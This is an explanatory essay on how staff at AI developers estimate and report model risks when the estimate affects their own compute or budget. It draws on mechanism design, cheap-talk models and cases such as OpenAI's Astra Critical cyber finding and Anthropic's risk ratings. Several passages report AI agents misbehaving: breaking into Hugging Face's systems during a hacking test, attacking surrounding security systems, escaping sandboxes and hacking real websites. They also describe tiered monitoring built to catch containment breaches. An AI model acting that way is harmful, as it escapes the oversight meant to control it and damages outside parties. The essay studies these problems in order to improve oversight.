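# Honest risk reporting inside AI developers when a team's estimate decides its own compute, freedom or budget

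## What a risk register is, and when honest reporting pays

Staff at AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI estimate how likely their own models are to help someone build a weapon, work against their operators or break out of the computers that hold them. Managers then use those estimates to decide which training runs continue (OpenAI paused some in 2026), which models customers may use, and how much computing power, or "compute", goes to safeguards.

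The people who know enough to estimate an AI system's risk usually work on that system, and many of them gain or lose depending on the answer. A team that reports a high risk may lose part of its training run. Economists have long studied similar situations in mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. Statisticians have worked on how to reward forecasts, and bank regulators have had to deal with banks that measure their own risks. AI developers have drawn on little of this work so far. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that even ordinary risk management, well established in other industries, has been applied only to a limited extent to the most capable general-purpose models.

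### What the register holds

A risk register is a maintained record of identified risks, each with an owner, an estimate of likelihood and harm, safeguards and a status. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), gives a template with twelve fields. The first four are a number, a priority, a category and a short description of a scenario, such as building work that cuts an unprotected fibre-optic cable and takes the finance systems offline. The next three are likelihood, impact and a rating that combines them. Three more give the type, cost and description of the response. The last two name the owner, who answers for the risk, and give its status.

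The reasoning behind the numbers goes into a separate document, the risk detail record, which holds the assumptions, the people involved and the dates of past and future assessments. Someone who reads only the register therefore can't see how a likelihood was estimated. The template calls for the risk as it stands before any further response, but Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to add the residual risk, meaning what remains afterwards. A team could honestly put the first at 6% and the second at 1%, so a likelihood that isn't labelled as one or the other is close to useless for a decision.

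In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a risk register for AI developers. It still names each risk's owner, and it gives the risk level before and after safeguards for the company's riskiest model. It adds a key risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a certain level too. In their made-up example, a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, requires a specified grade of security to keep the yearly risk of major economic damage under 1%. They concede that nobody can yet draw such links with much confidence.

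Neither list of fields has a line for what the person supplying the estimate stands to gain or lose by it.

### Safety cases and published risk reports

Two other documents contain risk estimates but serve different purposes. One is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In the industries that developed it, engineers start the safety case when design begins and update it until they retire the system. It depends on the same work as a risk register: finding, assessing and controlling hazards, and setting an acceptable level of risk. Without that work, a safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers run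 this risk because most AI safety cases so far focus on the moment of deployment.

The difference that matters for honesty is that a safety case is written to argue that the system is acceptable, and every reader knows this in advance. A register entry can record a 6% chance of a breach without arguing for any conclusion.

A published risk report is written for outsiders. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. Each covers the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards, the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. The public version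 may have redactions. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic used the August 2026 report to raise its broad rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Verbal ratings like these are hard to check against later events because almost any outcome fits them.

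Developers also face legal pressure to report risks. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on models that developers use internally, often for weeks or months before any release. But outside readers get a summary several steps removed from the people who first estimated the risk, and any error in that estimate carries into the later documents. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the reports but object that they rely largely on self-reporting.

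### A team with 500 units of compute

Suppose a training team has 500 units of compute and believes there is a 6% chance of a serious containment breach next quarter, such as a model reaching systems outside its test environment. Company policy sets a threshold of 3%. If the team reports a risk at or above that threshold, it loses 100 units of compute to added safeguards. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

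The team is the estimator, since it supplies the estimate. The decision-maker is whoever applies the policy and grants or withholds the compute. The team's 6% is private information because it depends on experience and half-formed worries that the decision-maker cannot look up. The stake is what the estimator gains or loses through the decision its estimate causes. Here the stake is 100 units, because the team keeps 400 units if it reports 6% and 500 if it reports 2%.

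Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyses this structure with an everyday example. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is below some threshold, and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. In Boutilier's model, the forecaster gains from a false forecast only if it crosses the threshold and changes the mayor's decision. The gain is the difference between what the two decisions are worth to the forecaster, given what the forecaster really believes about the weather, so a bigger lie gains no more. Likewise, the training team gains exactly as much from reporting 2.9% as from reporting 0.1%, and a team that really believed 2% would have no reason to lie.

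A breach would hurt the team too, which gives it some reason to report honestly. But even if the safeguards removed the whole 6% chance of a breach, the team would come out ahead by giving up 100 units only if it would lose more than about 1,667 units in a breach (100 divided by 0.06), over three times all the compute it has. Real safeguards remove only part of a risk, so the actual figure would be higher, and much of the harm from a breach would fall on people outside the team.

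A team can also have an incentive to overstate risk. Suppose the 100 units go to a safety team that runs the safeguards and also supplies the estimate. If the team believes the risk is 1% and says so, it gets nothing, but if it reports 3%, it gets 100 units. This arrangement is realistic. Quinn and colleagues describe senior managers using the combined registers to allocate resources, so tying budgets to reported risk is part of the purpose of a register.

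At AI developers, the pressure to underestimate risk is better documented than the pressure to overestimate it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that the early policies were meant as "forcing functions". A company that had called a model with certain abilities unsafe without certain safeguards would hurry to build them. The same commitment gave the company a reason not to find those abilities. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy in February 2026, since declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Campos and colleagues describe a more ordinary version, in which each layer of management has reason to pass good news upward and the leadership hears only a small fraction of the bad. The case that safety teams are under pressure to overestimate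 risk rests more on how budgets work than on reported examples. Even so, a decision-maker can't assume that every estimate is too low and add a few points, because the correction would be wrong for some teams and the others would learn to adjust their estimates to offset it.

Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must have reasons to be candid and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. But the experts who draft the report work for the company whose plans it affects.

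### The revelation principle

An arrangement is incentive-compatible if people do best under it by reporting what they believe. The 3% policy is not incentive-compatible for the training team. The idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into an outcome. A register with a threshold attached is a mechanism in this sense.

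According to the revelation principle, anything an arrangement can achieve when everyone acts in their own interest can also be achieved by asking people what they know, under rules that make it in their interest to answer truthfully. Allan Gibbard formulated a first version in 1973, and several economists, including Roger Myerson, independently extended it later that decade.

*Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a public guide to the 2007 economics award from the Nobel Prize, has an example that helps show why this holds. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Both name a price at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between. Erika does better by asking for more than the piano is worth to her, and Peter by offering less than it is worth to him. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between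 0 and 1, and each price is a linear function of that person's valuation, then at best the piano changes hands only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4.

A broker could instead ask both for their true valuations, work out the shaded prices they would otherwise have named, and apply the old rule to those. Neither has any reason to lie to the broker, because a lie would only produce another price that they could have named before and chose not to. Both now tell the truth, but the same trades happen, so the trades lost to shading stay lost. When the piano is worth only 1/10 more to Peter than to Erika, she still keeps it.

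The principle means that anyone designing a register need only consider arrangements where honesty is the team's best choice. If none of those works, nothing else will. Suppose the decision-maker has only the training team's word, and the team wants as much compute as it can get, whatever the risk. If different reports brought different amounts of compute, the team would choose the report that brought the most. Honesty can therefore be its best choice only if every report brings the same amount, in which case the report can't affect how much compute the team gets. A longer questionnaire, an extra meeting or another round of signatures won't solve this if it only adds more of the team's word. The arrangement must include something from outside, such as a payment that depends on whether a breach occurs, or an inspection.

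The principle assumes that the decision-maker will stick to the announced rule. A team has reason to hold back if it expects managers to tighten the threshold after seeing its honest answer. An arrangement that can produce a good outcome may also produce bad ones if people expect different things of each other, even when they act just as sensibly. The decision-maker needs effort as well as candour, because a team could faithfully report a belief it spent only ten minutes forming. Myerson's Nobel lecture treats hidden effort, like private information, as something people will not supply without suitable incentives.

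### Four ways an estimate goes wrong

Suppose the register puts the probability of the breach at 2%, and a well-informed outsider with no stake would have said 6%. The gap could have at least four explanations, which call for different remedies.

The team may have lied, writing 2% when it believed 6%. This is the case that incentive compatibility addresses directly. It is also the case most likely to leave evidence, since people who believe the figure is 6% tend to act on that belief and to write things to each other that are inconsistent with the register.

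A convenient choice of method is a more awkward problem. The team has to decide what counts as "serious", how far back to look for past incidents, and whether to test the model with its usual tools. Three reasonable combinations of these choices might give estimates of 2%, 4% and 7%. If the team enters the 2% because it is convenient, and accurately describes how it got there, every statement in the file is still true. AI developers have left plenty of room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on whether it defines acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

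Definitions can also shift between one estimate and the next. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. That may well be right, and nothing about the change shows bad faith, but a better definition and an easier one can look the same from outside. Setting the method before anyone sees the results would address this problem better than rewarding sincerity.

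Self-serving judgement, which is well documented in experiments, can also distort the estimate. The team questions the alarming evidence closely, accepts the reassuring evidence without the same scrutiny, and comes to believe the 2% figure. It reports what it believes, so an arrangement that only secures sincere reports will not correct the error. Campos and colleagues would separate the people who advise on a risk from the managers who decide about it, with a chief risk officer who owns none of the risks. A reward for accuracy might also help, if it were large enough to make the team want to know the answer.

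Finally, the team may have made an honest error. Estimates of rare events are often wrong by a factor of three with nobody at fault, and one quarter's experience will rarely expose the mistake. A quarter without a breach is 98% likely if the true risk is 2%, and 94% likely if it is 6%. The direction of the errors can distinguish honest mistakes from lies, convenient methods and self-serving judgements. When the estimator has nothing to gain, errors should fall on both sides of the truth, though a whole field can make the same mistake. The other three tend to favour the estimator. Detecting that bias takes many entries, and someone has to have recorded who stood to gain from each.

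## How AI developers tie risk estimates to training, release and compute

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a risk rating can delay a product, hold up a training run or commit the company to expensive security work. The consequences of a bad rating are quite different at the two companies, and they determine how much a team could gain by avoiding one.

### From estimate to decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Staff test new models and report what the models can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

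The two serious ratings are High and Critical. A High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to secure the model during development, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against misalignment before its own staff use it on a large scale. A High rating in self-improvement brings only the security requirement. If a model is rated Critical in any category, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The step from High to Critical would therefore affect a training team most, because it would hold up the training run itself rather than the launch.

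According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, a model's rating reflects a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than any single test score. Some tests can show that a model falls short of a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it couldn't rule that out.

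At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do about it. Under Anthropic's policy, the officer also oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, so one person helps approve an estimate that may affect a budget they oversee. Colleagues provide some check, since at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and staff can complain anonymously. A complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are imposing similar risks anyway.

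A bad rating has milder consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's most demanding threshold concerns the automation of AI research. If a model crosses it, the company must get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. It also plans to log all critical development work and run ambitious security projects. Its promises to delay development depend on what competitors are doing. For example, if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may lead AI development instead.

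Whatever the merits of that reason, it means that staff have less at stake when they report whether a model has crossed the threshold. It also means that the public gets less protection when staff report that a model has crossed it.

Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. For models that might undermine human control while in use inside the company, version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework lists mitigations that Maheshwari and colleagues describe as illustrative. A team can't work out from illustrative mitigations how much time or compute it would lose if it received a worse rating.

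### Astra, August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters where frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reported in July that outside safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its Critical line. A model passes one version of that line if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

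Astra was a different, still unreleased model and had no part in the break-in. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Its previous models had rated no higher than High. OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and put monitors on every use in which the model acts through tools, including training and testing. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

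OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave more detail on the delays. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for staff to move them into more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

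The new monitoring runs in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved alarm is therefore meant to stop the work, whereas a busy team usually keeps working after an ambiguous warning.

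OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights, so this is not 20% of the company's total compute. Suppose the invented training team with 500 units of compute did only monitored inference and its allocation stayed fixed. Monitoring would then use about 83 units and leave 417 for the work itself, since 20% of 417 is 83. The 100-unit stake in that example is therefore about the right size, at least for a team that spends most of its compute running models.

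By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

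In the same document, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The large training run had restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI would first give access to the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which according to Fortune (2026) included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

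The Astra finding is the best public example of an unwelcome risk estimate that set back the company that made it. OpenAI announced the finding within a day of reaching it and described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is less clear how much of the setback the estimate caused, because OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding, and had started pausing work before the finding. Staying quiet about an even more capable model would also have been unusually risky after a public break-in. And a company that calls its next model dangerously capable is also advertising the model's abilities to customers.

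The "halt" was also flexible. It lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. Work that met the new rules continued throughout, and the company went from "cannot rule out" to "sufficient for release" in 25 days. That may have been entirely reasonable, given how much engineering it did in that time. But a team facing a Critical rating can argue about both the rating and the standard that ends the halt, so a process that checks only the rating does not protect the standard from pressure.

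### How judgement enters Anthropic's ratings

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. To apply the speed criterion, someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The Next Web reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, and that the company considered its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

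Risk estimates used to rely more on tests. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had made the same point in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and safety. Axios quoted Anthropic as saying in its August risk report that it was less confident in its assessment of an internal model, "Model 2", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

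For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic based this decision primarily on a survey of only 16 employees. Even if all 16 had answered no, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of similar staff answering yes, at the usual 95% level, because 0.83 to the 16th power is about 0.05. The respondents also worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer.

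In its summary of the review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that favored its conclusion, though a single error proves nothing about motive. METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because later tests, and the absence of any reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field, supported it. Judging Anthropic only on whether its rating was right would have missed the weakness of the survey evidence.

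The ratings are given in words, and neighbouring ones are hard to tell apart. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought would not be tolerable with more capable models. Two months later, the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 first described the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the main text, whereas the August change to "low" was deliberate.

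The reasoning behind the August rating is more explicit than any of this suggests. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, an unknown kind that would show up across many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular ones. For each, the risk is the product of three terms:

risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

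Adding the three products gives the total. The formula is sound, but Anthropic fills it with grades such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If each grade could cover a threefold range of probabilities or harms, the product of three grades could vary by a factor of 27, far more than the threefold gap between 2% and 6% on the invented team's register. According to thezvi, the case on misalignment that appears only in particular situations rests mostly on Anthropic's experience so far.

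The overall argument supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Judgement therefore raised the risk rating in this case, against the company's apparent interest. But the higher rating did little to constrain the company. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, and it had no plan to sell Model 2. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report and did not. Anthropic's handling of a doubtful case would be more informative if a large training run depended on the rating.

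### Compute set aside for safety

People in AI safety often speak of a developer's "safety budget". Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* uses the term to mean how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety, from paying for a monitor to not training a model at all. Compute is the easiest part of this budget to count, and so the easiest to make promises about.

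OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Press reports that month, citing people familiar with the team, said management had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute and that it had never come close to receiving the promised 20%.

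The wording of the pledge made this easy because it gave OpenAI four years to deliver, so the company could put off most of the allocation without clearly breaking the pledge. Outsiders also had no figures to check. The pledge covered only compute secured by mid-2023, so it would have become a shrinking share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

Unlike the 2023 pledge, the 20% for monitoring in 2026 depends on risk estimates. It is an estimate of ongoing overhead, which rises or falls with the amount of work covered by the monitoring rules. A team can reduce this by keeping a model's rating below the level at which those rules apply. OpenAI wrote in August that it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research, and Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that its policy has "sufficient resources", but neither company attached a share of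 compute to these promises.

### What the law requires

The halt clause that OpenAI applied to Astra is voluntary. The legal duties come from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models.

Maheshwari and colleagues describe the text of the two state laws as substantially identical. Each requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. Before using a model extensively in-house, developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must follow their own frameworks, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the contents, so a company with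 a vague framework can comply while committing to very little.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If the team that writes 2% in the register believes the risk is 6%, and the company knows this, publishing the 2% looks like a violation. If the company doesn't know, it may well have spoken in good faith. If the team reached 2% through a convenient but defensible method and described that method accurately, there may be no false statement.

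Europe's rules are more detailed but less certain in scope. The code binds only the companies that sign it, although others must still show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing or overseeing other models. They must also assess the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, and protect against sabotage or escape by their models. But as Maheshwari and colleagues point out, the act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use. The act is stronger than the state laws on false statements. If a provider of general-purpose models gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a European Commission request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

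### Do developers have much reason to mislead?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, think developers face "only weak incentives to mislead" in their reports because regulators and others can hold a claim against them if it later turns out to be false or incomplete. SB 53 puts these claims on record by requiring developers to publish how they assess and reduce risk.

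There is some support for this, since both companies have published findings that embarrassed them. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered a test in which its models had unintended access to the internet across 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. thezvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, judged that the company revealed a good deal that it did not have to. A developer strongly inclined to deceive would presumably have left this out.

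But a record deters lying only if somebody can later show that it was wrong. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders often can't verify a report on internal models, and that a developer could understate the risk if nobody checks. They point to METR's first review of internal models at four companies as a start. They also note that pressure to disclose can discourage a company from investigating risks thoroughly. A record is even less of a deterrent for rare catastrophes, because if a developer reports a 6% risk as 2%, the catastrophe usually won't happen and the outcome won't reveal the understatement.

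A Redwood Research post predicts that if a government limited the yearly risk of AI takeover that developers may impose, the problem would be inaccurate risk assessments rather than too loose a limit. Its author expects the real risk to be on the order of 10% or 20% a year, far more than a regulator who believed the figure would accept, so a company that wants to keep operating would have to produce an assessment below the limit. Many people would dispute the 10–20% estimate, but the argument also works with smaller numbers, as long as the true risk is above the limit and the developer is unwilling to stop.

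The small size of some penalties is another reason not to rely on the record. A fine of $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a leading model by several weeks, though a European fine or a lasting loss of trust would not be. Companies also rarely need to lie, because they can change the test. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's models may give significant help to people seeking novel weapons but do not meet the reworded threshold, which is no longer based on significant help. Anthropic disclosed both facts, so nobody could call its report false. thezvi now expects any leading developer to adjust its threshold, or find some other way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless.

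Charnock and colleagues are therefore probably right about outright false statements by companies, but too optimistic if "mislead" includes choosing a favourable method or definition. Their argument also concerns the developer as a whole, whereas the training team that would lose 100 units of compute doesn't sign the published report, pay the fine or answer to the regulator. The public record therefore gives that team very little reason to write 6% instead of 2%.

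## Unchecked estimates, opposed advocates and independent estimators

A manager who reads the training team's 2% estimate in the register usually has no way to check it. Economists call this kind of report cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Cheap talk can still convey some information if both sides want roughly the same outcome.

### How much an unchecked report can convey

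*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver, who has made no promises beforehand, then takes whatever action seems best, and that action affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will in effect reveal only which of several intervals contains the truth.

In the standard worked example, the truth is a point between 0 and 1, with every point equally likely. The receiver wants its action to match the truth, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a small fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the action and the one it wants. The sender could be a safety team that rates how dangerous a model is and always wants slightly stronger safeguards than management does, with a bias of 0.05. If management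 believed exact figures, the team would add 0.05 to each one. Management would learn to subtract 0.05, the team would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

A team can have reason to report broad grades truthfully because a false grade moves the decision a long way, often further than the team wants. Suppose the team can report "low", "medium" or "high", and management acts on the middle of the reported band. The team will report truthfully only if it has no preference between two neighbouring grades when its estimate is exactly on the boundary between them. If the lower band has width *v* and the upper band has width *w*, the two actions lie *v*/2 below the boundary and *w*/2 above it. Their midpoint is (*w* − *v*)/4 above the boundary and must equal the team's favourite action, which is 0.05 above the boundary. Each band must therefore be 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 wider than the one beneath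 it.

If three bands add up to 1 and each is 0.2 wider than the one before, their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. Four bands would need widths of at least 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, so at most three grades can be credible.

A training team usually leans the other way and wants slightly weaker safeguards than management does. With the same size of bias, the cut-offs flip to about 0.53 and 0.87. "Low" covers more than half the scale and rules out little, while "high" covers only the top 13%, so a "high" from this team is precise and alarming. For the safety team, "low" is the precise grade. If both teams fill in the same low/medium/high column, they are using different scales, so a reader has to know which team wrote an entry to interpret it properly. Switching to ten grades or to percentages would not help, because management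 would have to treat most of the extra grades as equivalent.

The number of credible grades falls quickly as the bias grows. The last column below gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) that remains after management hears the report.

| Bias | Most grades that stay credible | What a training team's lowest grade covers | Typical error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.06 |
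| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | the whole scale | 0.29 |

These figures depend on every point being equally likely, which is surely wrong for AI risks. The division into intervals holds without that assumption, and Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, approximates what happens in the general case when the bias is small. The table also gives the best case. Management might ignore every report, and then nobody would have a reason to make reports informative. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the finest workable set of grades if they could agree on one before the sender learned the truth.

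The training team with 500 units of compute faces a yes-or-no decision. If it cares only about compute, the manager can learn nothing from its report, as the revelation principle implies. But suppose a breach would hurt the team as much as losing 2,000 units, and the safeguards would remove the risk entirely. The team would then want the safeguards whenever the risk was 5% or more (100 divided by 2,000). Its manager wants them at 3% or more, initially considers any risk from 0 to 10% equally likely, and is free to interpret the team's report. A report of "under 5%" is now credible. The average risk in that range is 2.5%, so the manager lets the team keep its compute. This is the wrong decision when the risk is 4%, but the manager still does better on average than without the report.

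If the team would lose only 1,250 units from a breach, it would want safeguards only when the chance of a breach is 8% or higher. A report of "under 8%" would then mean the chance is 4% on average, which is still high enough for the manager to want safeguards, so the manager imposes them whatever the team reports. Whether the team's estimate is useful can therefore depend on how much the team would lose from a breach.

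Cheap talk also weakens the incentive to find things out. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), the sender chooses how closely to study the question, and a rougher study always takes less effort. The sender then reports everything it has learned, because it chose not to learn anything it would have withheld. A team that behaved this way would be completely candid with its manager but not very well informed.

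### Reluctant liars and sincere mistakes

People are more honest than this theory assumes. In the experiments in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001), participants played managers who knew a production cost that head office could not check. They asked head office for money to cover it and kept whatever they didn't spend. A purely selfish manager would have claimed the highest possible cost every time. Many participants gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, and they generally did not lie more when lying paid better. They were less honest under a contract that gave them a smaller share of the gains.

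Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds this reluctance to the theory by including a penalty for lying in the sender's payoff. Senders still exaggerate and receivers still discount, but for some of the possible true values the receiver can work out the truth exactly. A register could use this reluctance by having a named person state a specific belief, so that a convenient answer requires an outright lie. This would do less to stop people choosing convenient methods, which doesn't require a lie.

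Teams may also report less honestly than the laboratory results suggest. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit. They had predicted this, reasoning that sharing makes a false report easier to justify to oneself. The person who writes 2% in the register is protecting the whole team's compute and can think of that as loyalty.

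Self-serving judgement is harder to deal with because the person making it isn't lying. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit over a road accident. Participants took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the same file and predicted how much of a possible $100,000 a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than defendants, even though everyone could earn a small bonus for an accurate prediction. People can't correct a bias they don't notice, though a bigger bonus might have narrowed the gap.

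The timing of the role assignment mattered more than the bonus. When participants knew their role before they read the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. This result fits Babcock and Loewenstein's conclusion that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Warning people about the bias didn't help, but having them list the weaknesses of their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%.

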